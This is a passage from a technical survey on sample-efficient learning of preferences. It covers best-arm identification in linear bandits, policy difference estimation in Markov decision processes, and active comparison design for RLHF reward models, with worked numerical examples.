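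A simulation shows how ignoring the baseline can affect a learner. It ran each method 100 times with δ = 0.1 on a near-copy problem with ten dimensions, an angle of 0.2, θ = 2e₁ and a baseline that fluctuated around 1.

| Method | Average queries | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Kim's algorithm | 188,000 | 0% |
| One-shot design, given the smallest gap | 387,000 | 0% |
| Elimination method from 2025 | 1,882,000 | 0% |
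| RAGE | 22,000 | 100% |

RAGE stopped early and chose the wrong option every time. Adding one point to every answer is enough to cause this. Because RAGE mostly queries e₁ and e₂, it would estimate the first two weights as 3 and 1 instead of 2 and 0, and so value the near-copy at 3.14 and the true best option at 3. More questions would only increase its confidence in the wrong answer. On a second problem, with 100 random options, Kim's algorithm was wrong in 1% of runs but used about 2.0 million questions, while the 2025 method used 1.5 million and was wrong in 10%.

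Kim also tested the algorithm on real ratings of eight jokes by 50,699 people, some of whom rated nearly all jokes high or low. Each query asked a random person about one joke. The algorithm found the joke with the highest average rating in 97% of runs, using about 62,000 queries on average. The 2025 method needed 267,000 and a standard elimination method needed 106,000, and both succeeded in 98% of runs. These figures depend on tuning, since Kim set the algorithm's constants below the values the proof requires and chose the standard method's noise setting based on its results.

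In a simpler test with 5,000 ratings, correcting for the baseline put the right joke first in 69% of runs, compared with 58% for plain averages. With 100 runs each, that difference could be due to chance.

*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits* (Maynard-Zhang, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) allows θ itself, rather than only the baseline, to change from one query to the next. The learner has a fixed budget and must name the option with the highest average value over the whole period. If we picture the options as points in space with a surface stretched tightly around them, only comparisons between corners joined by an edge matter, because a corner that beats all its neighbors is the best option overall.

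## Which parts of a reward must be learned to choose the best policy?

So far, each option has been a single thing, such as a house or a holiday. A robot fetching food makes many choices in a row, and each one affects what it can do next. The standard model for this is the *Markov decision process*. At every step the agent is in some *state* and takes an *action*, which earns a reward and leads to a new state. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of reaching each new state from the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, and its *value* is the average total reward it earns.

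Even a small process with 20 states and four actions has 4²⁰ policies, or about a trillion, but only 80 state-action pairs. If each pair has its own average reward, the reward parameter θ is a list of 80 unknown numbers.

### Policies as options

A policy's *visitation vector* f has one entry for each state and action, which is the average number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up gives the policy's value:

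value = f·θ.

This is the form that an option's value has in the transductive problem. The policies are the options, with visitation vectors as their features, and the queries are questions about the reward for one action in one state. (Many models discount later rewards, in which case later visits count for less.)

Suppose the food-collecting robot from the first section can take one route that reaches the cherry and the apple or another that reaches the cherry and the corn. With the foods in the order cherry, pear, apple, corn, the visitation vectors are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). Their difference is (0, 0, 1, −1), so the rewards for the cherry and the pear don't affect which route is better. In general, a reward can affect the choice only if some candidate policies collect it more often than others.

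If the agent knows every visitation vector, the transductive lower bound applies unchanged. Each query concerns a single entry of θ, so the variance in its numerator becomes

the sum over states and actions of (f\*(s,a) − f(s,a))² / λ(s,a),

where f\* belongs to the best policy, f to a rival, and λ(s,a) is the share of questions about action a in state s. With only two candidate policies, a single direction matters, as in the near-copy benchmark. The best design therefore asks about each state and action in proportion to the difference in visits, and the complexity is the square of the total difference over the square of the gap.

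### Comparing policies without valuing them

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error, the best earlier methods estimated each policy's value separately and then subtracted. Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether estimating only the differences would be enough. In their setting, the agent must visit a state to observe its reward, so λ must be the visitation vector of some exploration policy.

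Write ‖f‖² for the sum of f(s,a)²/λ(s,a). For each step of the process, the two measures of difficulty are

- **differences:** min over λ of the max over rivals of ‖f\* − f‖² / Δ²
- **separate values:** min over λ of the max over rivals of (‖f\*‖² + ‖f‖²) / Δ²,

and adding over the steps gives the total. An agent is always in exactly one state, so the entries of f for a single step add up to 1, and ‖f‖² is then at least 1 for every λ. The difference between two policies has no such minimum, and ‖f\* − f‖² can be close to zero.

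Narang and colleagues use a process with two steps and four states to show how much the two measures can differ. As an everyday version, suppose a company is choosing between two rules for what a delivery robot does when nobody is home. The robot can leave every parcel on the doorstep or take every parcel to a neighbor.

| Situation on a real delivery | Probability | Reward for doorstep | Reward for neighbor |
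|---|---|---|---|
| Customer at home | 97% | – | – |
| Nobody home, dry weather | 2% | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody home, rain | 1% | 0 | 1 |

Both rules also earn one point for setting out, and they act identically when the customer is at home. The doorstep rule is therefore worth 1.02 points and the neighbor rule 1.01. The company can also stage a test delivery to an empty house, either in dry weather or under a sprinkler.

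The rules differ only when nobody is home. Their visitation vectors differ by 0.02 for each of the two actions in dry weather and by 0.01 for each action in rain, or 0.06 in total. The difference measure is thus 0.06²/0.01² = 36. If we replace the 1% with p and keep the other probabilities in proportion, the measure is (6p)²/p² = 36 for every p. When customers are absent less often, the gap between the rules shrinks, but the effect of an error in the estimated rewards shrinks by the same factor.

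For separate values, the numerator is at least 2 in each of the two steps, so the measure is at least 4/p², or 40,000. The difference measure is therefore smaller by a factor of order p². Most of the extra effort would go into learning exactly how much a delivery to a customer at home is worth, although both rules earn the same from it. (Narang and colleagues give 15 instead of 36, because their calculation counts visits to states without dividing them between the two actions.)

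### Learning how often a situation arises

The difference measure doesn't account for uncertainty about the dynamics. Suppose the company knows every reward in the table but not the probabilities. The neighbor rule would be better if rain were twice as common as dry weather when nobody is home, instead of half as common. The company can't learn how common it is from staged deliveries, only from real ones, and the customer is at home for 97% of those.

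The change-of-measure argument gives the minimum number of real deliveries needed. Each delivery provides, on average, p·ln 2 of evidence against the possibility that the two probabilities are swapped. For p = 1% that is about 0.007, so at δ = 0.05 the company needs at least 2.65/0.007, or about 380 deliveries. For p = 0.1% it needs at least 3,800, even though the difference measure is 36 in both cases.

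Narang and colleagues used this argument to prove that every reliable procedure needs at least on the order of (1/p)·ln(1/δ) samples in the example. Al-Marjani and colleagues had proved in 2023 that the difference measure is a lower bound for such problems, but they counted only the samples needed to learn rewards. An agent that has to discover the dynamics must also learn how often it will reach the states where its policies disagree.

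### Why contextual bandits are different

This extra data isn't needed in a *contextual bandit*, where each situation (the context) arises by chance and the agent's action doesn't affect the next one. For example, a website might choose an article for each visitor. Narang and colleagues proved that estimating the differences between policies is enough here, up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, even if the agent doesn't know how common each context is. An earlier method by Li and colleagues required this knowledge.

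If the delivery company couldn't stage tests, it would face a contextual bandit and could learn about the relevant rewards only when customers were out. If it tried both actions equally often, a situation with probability q would contribute q²/(q/2) for each action, or 4q for both. The total would be 4 × 3p = 12p, and the difference measure would rise from 36 to 12p/p² = 12/p, which is 1,200 for p = 1%. By the time the company had learned the rewards, it would have seen enough real deliveries to know how common each situation is.

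Contextual bandits aren't necessarily easier. Learning the probabilities adds little because learning the rewards already takes so long. Narang and colleagues prove that it also adds little in longer processes, as long as the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. An agent that can go straight to the states it wants to study learns their rewards quickly, and then learning the probabilities can take most of the time.

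An agent with limited data can also settle for less than the best policy. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) studies this for fixed records of people who received one of two treatments. Finding a policy that beats giving everyone the same treatment can take much less data than finding the best policy, because it doesn't require learning which treatment is better for types of people who respond almost equally to both.

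### Learning one policy and then the deviations

Narang and colleagues address this by learning how a single *reference policy* behaves and then estimating how every other policy deviates from it. In the example, the company can run the doorstep rule on real deliveries and score how much better it did on each than the neighbor rule would have done. The score is +1 when nobody is home in dry weather, −1 when nobody is home in rain, and 0 otherwise. The scores average 2p − p = p, which is the gap. Their squares average 3p, so the number of deliveries needed is proportional to 3p/p² = 3/p.

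For longer processes, let Q(s,a) be the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. The quantity that replaces 3p is

U = the sum over steps of the average of (Q(s, π's action) − Q(s, the reference's action))²,

where the average is over the states that the reference policy reaches. Without the square, this sum would be exactly the difference in value between the two policies. The square prevents gains in some states from cancelling losses in others, which is why U can be much larger than the gap.

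Once the agent knows how often the reference policy visits each state, it can work out another policy's visit frequencies step by step by tracking how they differ from the reference policy's. The difference starts at zero because both policies start in the same place. It grows only where the policies act differently, and the dynamics carry it to later states. The agent needs precise knowledge of the dynamics only to track this difference.

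Their algorithm, PERP (Policy Elimination with Reference Policy), works in rounds:

1. Choose as the reference the remaining policy whose largest estimated U, compared with the other remaining policies, is smallest.
2. Run it often enough to estimate how frequently it reaches each state.
3. Explore the states and actions where the other policies deviate from it, to learn their rewards and where they lead.
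4. Estimate each policy's value relative to the reference, drop the policies that are clearly worse than the best, and halve the margin of error.

The number of runs it needs is the difference measure plus U/Δ² for the hardest rival, apart from logarithms, powers of the number of steps and a term that matters less when the gaps are small. Up to such factors, this is never worse than estimating the values separately. The example shows how large the improvement can be:

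| What the agent estimates | Difficulty | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, with staged deliveries | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| How often each situation arises, using a reference policy | 3/p | 300 | 3,000 |
| Rewards, without staged deliveries | 12/p | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Each rule's value separately | at least 4/p² | 40,000 | 4 million |

(The entries still need multiplying by constants and a logarithm.)

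Narang and colleagues point out that no extra data is needed to learn about the reference policy if some policy has already been running for a long time. A delivery company with years of records under the doorstep rule knows how often customers are out, so it only has to study the rewards in those situations. PERP's main drawback is that it has to list every candidate policy, which they concede takes too much computation for most practical uses.

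### Newer methods

Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, avoid the list by adapting top-two sampling. Their agent computes the best policy for its current estimates of the rewards and dynamics. It then draws possible processes from a widened posterior until it finds a challenger, which is a process in which that policy is not the best. A learning rule directs exploration towards the states and actions that provide the most evidence against challengers.

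Each visit provides evidence from both the reward and the next state, so their lower bound includes the sampling that the difference measure misses. They proved that the method matches this bound as δ goes to zero if there is a single best policy and the reward noise is normally distributed. The method takes about as much computing time per run as ordinary planning methods, and it needed fewer runs than existing methods in their experiments.

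Sometimes the agent can't try its policies at all. In *Ask to Learn* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the learner starts with a fixed set of records and can query a simulator. In one example, on cancer treatment, the learner picks a patient's condition and the stage of treatment, but a model of physicians' behavior picks the treatment, and the simulator returns the outcome. The algorithm directs its queries to the comparisons between policies that the records leave uncertain. It needed 3 to 22 times fewer queries than methods that spread them evenly or filled gaps in the records.

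If the model of physicians never chooses a certain treatment for some patients, no number of queries to the simulator will show what that treatment would do for them. The learner then has only the original records to rely on, and it may have to stop without being able to guarantee that its policy is good enough. Zhang and colleagues' stopping rule allows for this.

### When only the person's values are unknown

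An agent that asks a person about their preferences often already knows the dynamics or can easily simulate them. It can then calculate how often each policy reaches each state, so it only has to learn the rewards. The negative result for sequential problems doesn't apply to this agent, because it doesn't need to learn any transition probabilities. The difference measure is the right one here, and λ can be any set of proportions, since the agent can ask about a state without visiting it.

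In the delivery example with σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, such an agent needs at least 5.3 × 36, or about 190 questions. Two thirds of them should be about dry weather and one third about rain, split equally between the doorstep and the neighbor. It never has to ask how much a delivery to a customer at home is worth.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two rules can differ in value by at most 0.03, because they act differently on only 3% of deliveries. A company that accepts a loss of that size can pick either rule without asking anything. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in learning by trial and error, where a state with two nearly equal actions adds to the sample complexity only in proportion to how often any policy visits it.

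All this depends on the simulated visits being accurate. If the agent's simulator swapped the probabilities of rain and dry weather, the agent would learn the person's rewards correctly and still choose the neighbor rule. As with errors in the linear formula, more answers wouldn't reveal the mistake, so it seems wise to check the simulated visits in the states where the policies disagree.

Researchers had used this idea to learn rewards before the theory existed. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012), the agent keeps a lower and an upper bound on each reward. It finds the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, and the rival policy that would cause that loss. For each state and action, it multiplies the width of the reward's remaining interval by the number of visits under one of these two policies. It then asks whether the reward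 with the largest product is above the middle of its interval. On a problem of allocating computing resources to two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action, this method asked about 12% of them on average, while a method that planned for the lowest possible rewards asked about 68%. The answers in this model contain no noise, so the agent never has to repeat a question.

The food example comes from a 2021 method by Lindner and colleagues, which allows for noisy answers. The method draws possible rewards from the posterior and finds a good policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain and asks the question expected to reduce that uncertainty most. Lindner and colleagues tested it on a simulated swimming robot that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 queries, its policy fell short of the best by 2.4 points, compared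 with 13.3 for a method that tried to learn the reward as precisely as possible. The method is designed for a single environment. Learning a reward model that must later work under other dynamics, as in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), requires different questions.

Sometimes the agent knows the goal but not the limits a person would set on how to reach it. A car maker can easily calculate how fast each driving program reaches its destination, but it has to ask passengers whether the ride feels safe and comfortable. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) treats this as finding the best option that satisfies an unknown constraint. Once the agent has found an acceptable program, it can ignore all slower ones. The number of queries needed for the others depends on how close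 each is to the limit of what passengers accept, rather than on the differences between programs. In a driving simulation, the paper's method needed about 100,000 queries with its full guarantee. Narrower margins of error, tuned by hand, reduced this to about 1,000 but removed the guarantee. The method still found the right program every time, as long as the margins weren't too narrow.

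## What changes when the answers are people's comparisons?

People often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to score either one. Developers of language models rely on this in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Labelers compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model rates highly. Each question is about a pair of options but the final choice is a single option, so the problem is transductive.

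### What one comparison reveals

The standard model of such answers is the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952. If two options have rewards r_A and r_B, a person prefers A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the probabilities of all answers unchanged, because the answers depend only on differences in reward. As with a changing baseline, the learner therefore needs a zero point, such as staying at home, to find out whether any holiday is worth taking.

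An answer counts as 1 if A wins and 0 otherwise. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the difference in reward is the answer minus p, the probability that A wins. The variance of that slope, p(1−p), is the answer's *information* about the difference. After n answers, the estimated difference has a variance of about 1/(n·p(1−p)).

| Difference in reward | Chance of preferring the better option | Information p(1−p) | Minimum answers to find out which is better, at δ = 0.05 |
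|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.249 | 2,120 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 24 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.3 |

The last column, derived from the change-of-measure argument, is 2.65 divided by the evidence per answer against a tie. For a difference of 0.1, it equals the minimum for two options that the learner scores separately with a noise of one point, because n answers estimate the difference with a variance of 4/n in both cases.

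The last two columns measure different things. An answer about a near-tie gives the most information about the size of the difference, but finding the sign takes thousands of answers. When the difference is 3, people nearly always give the same answer, which settles the sign quickly but hardly shows whether the difference is 3 or 5.

### Informative questions and important signs

Which comparison is informative is a separate question from which unknown sign matters for the goal, so the table does not imply that a learner should always ask about near-ties.

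When options share features, the size of the contrast also affects how informative a comparison is. Suppose each extra day at a resort is worth 0.5 points, and the learner wants to estimate this value. Two stays that differ by one day are close to a tie, and comparing them gives only 0.235 units of information about the value of a day. A difference of five days gives 1.75 units, over seven times as much, although people prefer the longer stay 92% of the time. At ten days the information falls to 0.66 units, because almost everyone gives the same answer. With scores instead of comparisons, a larger contrast always gives more information.

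Which comparisons matter depends on what the learner will do with them. If the two worst holiday plans are almost tied, the assistant can book the best plan without knowing which of those two is worse.

### Three goals and their designs

A learner may want to know θ itself, to predict the winner of every pair on a list, or to find only the best option. Write x for the difference between the feature vectors of the two options in a question. The information per question is then

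A(λ) = the sum of λ_x · p_x(1−p_x) · x xᵀ,

which is the matrix from the linear model with each question weighted by the information in its answer.

| Goal | What the best design makes as small as possible |
|---|---|
| Estimate θ | The largest xᵀA(λ)⁻¹x over all pairs (G-optimal), or the volume of the confidence set for θ (*D-optimal*) |
| Get every listed pair right | The largest xᵀA(λ)⁻¹x / (x·θ)² over the listed pairs |
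| Find only the best option | The same fraction, but only over pairs that include the best option |

The number of comparisons needed can depend heavily on the goal. Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 0.1 and 0 and no features in common. Putting all three in the right order takes at least 2,120 comparisons at δ = 0.05, because the last two rewards are so close. Finding the best response takes only about 17, if each comparison includes it.

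*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of the first goal. Its delivery robot asks people to choose between two routes, picking the pair whose comparison should reveal the most about all the weights in the person's reward. It can also use an imagined map, for instance with gravel in place of grass, if the real one would reveal less. This suits a robot that will later have to find its way in other places.

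### A design for getting every pair right

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, address the second goal. They argue that earlier methods for RLHF used general-purpose designs that don't suit this goal. Their learner must correctly predict the preferred response in every pair on a list, with probability at least 1−δ, and it can use earlier answers to choose which pair to ask about next.

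Uncertainty about the difference between two options is harmless when the difference is far enough from zero. Suppose the learner estimates the difference in one pair at 3 ± 2 and in another at 0.2 ± 0.5. A G-optimal design depends only on the widths of these intervals, so it favors the first pair, even though that whole interval is above zero and the learner already knows the winner. The second interval is narrower but includes zero, so the learner doesn't yet know which option wins.

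The learner therefore has to bring each margin of error below the size of the difference, as in the derivation of H_lin. The number of questions needed is proportional to

ρ* = min over designs λ of the max over listed pairs of xᵀA(λ)⁻¹x / (x·θ)².

Dividing by the squared difference is what separates this from the G-optimal design. Since θ is unknown, Zhao and Jun's algorithm approaches the ideal design in stages:

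1. Ask an opening batch of questions from a G-optimal design to get a rough estimate of θ.
2. Compute the design that best estimates the differences in the undecided pairs, using the current estimate of θ to calculate p(1−p).
3. Ask those questions, then set aside every pair whose estimated difference is larger than the round's margin of error.
4. Halve the margin and repeat steps 2 and 3 until no pair is left.
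5. Ask all the questions from these rounds a second time, and fit the final reward model to the new answers only.

The last step is needed because the margins of error are valid only for questions fixed in advance. A learner that only has to identify the best option can skip it, but this learner must produce a reward model with a guarantee.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs on the order of ρ* questions plus terms of order d²/κ, where κ is the smallest p(1−p) of any pair. Zhao and Jun describe this as the first guarantee for the problem that adapts to the instance. But the d²/κ terms can be very large. With 100 pairs, 15 features, differences of at most 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula for the opening batch gives more than six million questions. Zhao and Jun used 75 instead in their simulation of that size.

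The lower bound has the same form as the characteristic time. Every δ-correct procedure needs at least ln(1/(2.4δ)) units of evidence against each θ′ that would reverse some listed pair. A later version of the paper shows that this bound is at least 8κρ* · ln(1/(2.4δ)), so ρ* measures difficulty well as long as no pair is very one-sided.

ρ* overestimates the number of answers needed for very one-sided pairs. For a single pair with a difference of 6, where people agree 99.75% of the time, the variance formula suggests about 22 answers per unit of evidence, but the likelihoods show that 1.5 are enough. The estimate is too high because the formula measures how hard it is to estimate the size of the difference, while the goal requires only its sign.

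### The greedy version and its tests

Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler rule that avoids computing a design. It always asks about the pair with the highest value of

margin of error − |estimated difference|.

This is how much the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. In the example above, it is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

They compare the greedy rule with APO, a 2024 method by Nirjhar Das and colleagues that asks about the pair with the widest margin of error. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small difference ε and the rest with a difference of 1. APO keeps asking about all the pairs almost equally often and needs on the order of d/ε² questions. The greedy rule stops asking about a pair once its winner is clear, so it needs about d + 1/ε². For ten pairs and ε = 0.1, APO needs roughly 5,000 questions and the greedy rule 450, before multiplying both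 by the same constant and logarithm.

The greedy rule can still choose the wrong query when pairs share features. It selects the pair whose winner is most uncertain, even if comparing another pair would reduce that uncertainty more. Top-two sampling has the same weakness in the near-copy benchmark. Zhao and Jun's design-based algorithm avoids it.

The main test of the greedy rule used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, a large collection of human choices between two responses. A small language model, Gemma 2, turned the text into features, and the learner fitted only the weights on those features. It chose 50 pairs at a time, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The learner predicted held-out choices more accurately with the greedy rule than with any of five alternatives: random questions, APO, a D-optimal rule, asking about the pair closest to a predicted tie, and a rule that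 goes through the pairs in random order and skips those whose answers seem clear.

The D-optimal rule did well early but then improved little, while asking about predicted ties started slowly and caught up later. The greedy score combines the two rules' criteria, with a first term for uncertainty and a second for closeness to a tie. On another dataset, Nectar, the greedy rule was clearly ahead at first, but asking about predicted ties eventually did about as well.

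A second test checked whether the reward models picked better responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, another language model wrote eight responses and each reward model chose one. Two larger reward models judged the choices. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives at three numbers of questions, but some of the confidence intervals for its leads included zero. Its lead over the D-optimal rule was among the smaller ones.

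Zhao and Jun tested the design-based algorithm on simulated preferences, with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. The hard pairs had feature vectors only 0.15 units long and differences below 0.1. The algorithm settled more pairs than the alternatives after both 10,048 and 20,000 answers. Asking about predicted ties did much worse than the other methods because its questions went to the hard pairs. Those pairs all shared one direction apart from a small component along θ, so estimates for many easy pairs in other directions remained uncertain. The hard pairs were also less informative because their vectors were short. A pair in the same direction at full length would give about 40 times as much information.

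### Does a reward model have to rank everything?

Zhao and Jun object to judging a reward model only by the response it puts first. If the correct ranking of three responses is a, b, c, a model can pick a correctly and still confuse b with c. In their view, the purpose of a reward model is to capture how good all the responses are relative to each other, "not just to pick a winner".

How much this matters depends on how the model is used next. RLHF usually trains a language model to score highly while penalizing it for moving away from its earlier behavior. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, the ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to its earlier probability times exp(reward/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty.

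Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and were equally likely before training. With τ = 1, the trained model writes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, for an average reward of 1.58. If the reward model swaps the rewards of the second and third responses, the average falls to 1.42, so the order below the top response matters. With τ = 0.2, the trained model writes the best response over 99% of the time, and the same swap lowers the average by only 0.007.

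But ordering every pair correctly isn't enough in this setting either. Suppose the reward model scores the three responses 2, 1.9 and 0. Every pair is in the right order, but the second response now appears 44% of the time, and the average reward is again 1.42. Training a language model with a strong penalty requires accurate differences between rewards, which is closer to the first goal than to the second.

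The objection is weak for an agent that makes one choice from a fixed list. The holiday assistant gains nothing from ranking the plans it won't book, and in the example with rewards of 2, 0.1 and 0, a full ranking takes over a hundred times as many comparisons as finding the best option. Picking one of eight responses also requires only a winner, but the candidates are new each time, so the model has to be useful for later choices as well.

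### Earlier designs for human feedback

Language-model developers usually collect comparisons in large batches, because waiting for each answer before choosing the next pair is impractical. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) therefore choose all the pairs in advance. They compute a G-optimal design for the differences between responses to the same prompt, send the selected pairs to labelers, and fit θ once. They note that the learner gains little from comparing two excellent but similar responses, so it is often better to ask about responses other than the best ones.

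They aim to find a near-best response to every prompt. After T comparisons, the loss on the worst prompt is at most of order d/√T, up to a logarithmic factor, and they proved that no method can improve on that order in the worst case. The constants are too large for planning. Rewards in their model never differ by more than 2, and with d = 100 features, the upper bound falls below 2 only after more than 30 million comparisons.

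Scheid and colleagues rejected best-arm identification because the gap between two responses can be arbitrarily small. That is a good reason not to require the single best response, but the theory of best-arm identification also covers finding an option within ε of the best. Their own goal amounts to finding such an option for all prompts at once.

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) studied labelers who score or rank a whole list of answers to a question. Their method, Dope, computes a D-optimal design over the lists. The design needs at most d(d+1)/2 different lists, however many there are. They proved that the expected number of misordered pairs falls exponentially with the number of queries to labelers, at a rate that depends on the gaps. They concede that the design may not be the best for ranking, because it aims at accurate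 predictions for all the answers.

In simulations based on 2,000 questions from Nectar, Dope needed 150 labeled lists to match what an extended version of APO achieved with 500. On 2,000 questions from the Anthropic dataset, it needed 300 where the other methods needed 1,000. The labels came from a model fitted to the data, so they followed the assumed noise exactly. The tests stopped at 500 and 1,000 questions, so they may mostly reflect the early stage, when Zhao and Jun also found that D-optimal designs did well.

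A robot that learns from comparisons of its own behavior must also produce that behavior first. Finding the most informative pair of policies to compare generally takes too much computation. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) instead draw a random reward parameter, train a policy for it, and compare one run of that policy with a run of the previous one. A second version collects many runs and uses an optimal design to decide which pairs to show a person. In the variant for pure exploration, the random rewards are centered on zero instead of on the current estimate, so the answers affect what the robot finally learns but not what it tries next.

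| Method | Aim | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Scheid and colleagues | A near-best response to every prompt | Worst loss of order d/√T |
| APO | A near-best response to every prompt | Worst loss of order d/√T |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | The right order in every list | Expected errors fall exponentially with the number of questions |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | A good policy in a sequential task | Cumulative regret of order √(d³T/κ), and a separate bound for the final policy |
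| Zhao and Jun, design-based | The right winner in every listed pair | Number of questions depends on the instance, through ρ* |

The table omits logarithms, and κ is again the smallest p(1−p). None of these guarantees applies to finding a single best option with as few comparisons as possible.

### Asking the same question again

All these methods treat repeated answers as independent. Mukherjee and colleagues state this assumption and note that it lets a learner ask about the same list many times. But a person who has just chosen the beach holiday over the hiking trip will probably choose it again, if only from memory. The noise is then *persistent*, and a second answer adds little to the first. Zhao and Jun's main dataset is an extreme case because it has one fixed label per pair.

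Choosing questions well can reduce the number of answers a learner needs, but the reduction can depend on being able to repeat questions. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) gives an example with many points on a line, where the answer changes from almost always "no" to almost always "yes" around an unknown threshold. A learner that picks its questions can find the threshold by binary search, repeating each question a few times, and needs exponentially fewer answers than one that receives random questions. Here, asking about neighboring points should work nearly as well as repeating a question, because their answers are almost equally predictable. Without such neighbors, noise that stays the same when a question is repeated limits the reduction.

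*Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel, 2008) studies a learner that can compare each pair of n items only once. Each answer is right with some fixed probability above one half, say 80%. For large n, the learner cannot reliably find the exact order. For example, comparisons with other items don't help it rank the best two, because both are equally likely to win those comparisons. Only the single direct comparison between the two helps, and it is wrong 20% of the time.

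No choice of questions can then make a learner δ-correct for δ = 0.05. But Braverman and Mossel proved that, with high probability, the most likely order puts every item within O(log n) positions of its true place, and that about n·log n comparisons are enough to find such an order. The learner can therefore still produce a short list that very probably includes the best item.

The best option is easier to identify under the Bradley–Terry model, because it beats a weak rival more often than the runner-up does. If K options of similar value are each compared once with every other, the estimated difference between any two has a variance of about 2/(K·p(1−p)). For ten options and p(1−p) = 0.2, the variance is 1 after all 45 comparisons. The top two must then differ by about 1.6 for the estimate to put them in the right order 95% of the time. Repeating the questions to the same person won't help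 if their answers never change.

An agent can get around this by using features that many options share. To learn whether a buyer prefers a garden to a garage, it can ask about many different pairs of houses that differ in this way. Getting n answers about each of m pairs, rather than about just one pair, reduces the error variance from fixed misjudgements and fresh noise from s² + σ²/n to s²/m + σ²/(mn). For a given total number of answers, this variance is lowest when the agent asks about each pair once.

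Optimal designs tend to do the opposite and concentrate on a few questions. In the near-copy benchmark, almost all of the 54,000 or more answers are about a single option. That would be a terrible plan for a conversation with one person. It seems better to limit how often any question can appear, even if some of the questions asked are then somewhat less informative.

### Labelers who disagree

Asking different people the same question gives more independent answers, but those people may want different things. One common model gives each labeler a consistency β and multiplies the difference in reward by β. An answer's information about the difference is then β²·p(1−p), where p is the probability that the labeler picks a given option. Near a tie, a labeler with β = 2 provides four times as much information as one with β = 1. When the difference is 3, the labeler with β = 2 provides 0.010 units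 and the labeler with β = 1 provides 0.045, because the more consistent labeler almost always picks the option with the higher reward. The more consistent labeler is still the better one to ask if the goal is only to learn which option is better.

A learner can therefore choose the labeler along with the comparison. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that do this, including one that uses a D-optimal design to choose both. They also point out that one β per person may be too simple, since someone can be reliable about medical answers and careless about poetry. Other models let β vary with the topic or give each labeler a separate reward parameter.

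A single reward model for everyone can rank responses wrongly no matter how many answers it gets. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A by 3 points and 40% prefer B by 6. On average, B is better by 0.6 points. But A wins 57% of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the answers scores A about 0.3 points higher than B.

Someone has to decide whether the target is the average reward, the majority's choice, or a separate reward for each group. Comparisons alone can't settle this, partly because they don't distinguish strong preferences from consistent answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, and the 40% who prefer B answer more consistently. The 40% might care twice as much as the others, which would make B better on average, or they might care equally and answer more carefully, which would make A better.

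## When is it worth learning more than the choice requires?

A δ-correct agent's guarantee covers only the options on its list, and it holds only if the agent's model of the answers is right and the person's θ stays the same. In the transductive problem of Fiez and colleagues, the list of options is part of the definition, so adding an option creates a new problem. The agent that helped the house buyer never asked about rooms, because all three houses had five of them. It learned nothing about what a room is worth to the buyer, and its guarantee doesn't cover any choice that depends on that value.

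### A fourth house

Suppose a fourth house comes onto the market, with four rooms, a garden and no garage. Its features are (4, 1, 0) and its value is 0.70, just 0.05 below the best house. It differs from house 1 only by one room, so the agent now has to find out whether this buyer wants the extra room or would rather not have to heat and clean it. The fractions that matter in the complexity are

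(1/λ₁) / 0.05² for house 4, and (1/λ₂ + 1/λ₃) / 0.2² for house 2.

Both equal 500 when 80% of the questions are about rooms, 10% about the garden and 10% about the garage. The complexity therefore rises from 100 to 500, and the minimum number of questions at δ = 0.05 from 530 to 2,650.

If the house appears after the agent has finished, none of its 530 answers help it compare houses 1 and 4. It needs at least 2,120 more, all about rooms. The total is again 2,650, so the agent lost nothing by ignoring rooms at first, as long as the buyer is still willing to answer. Otherwise, the agent can only guess which of the two houses the buyer prefers.

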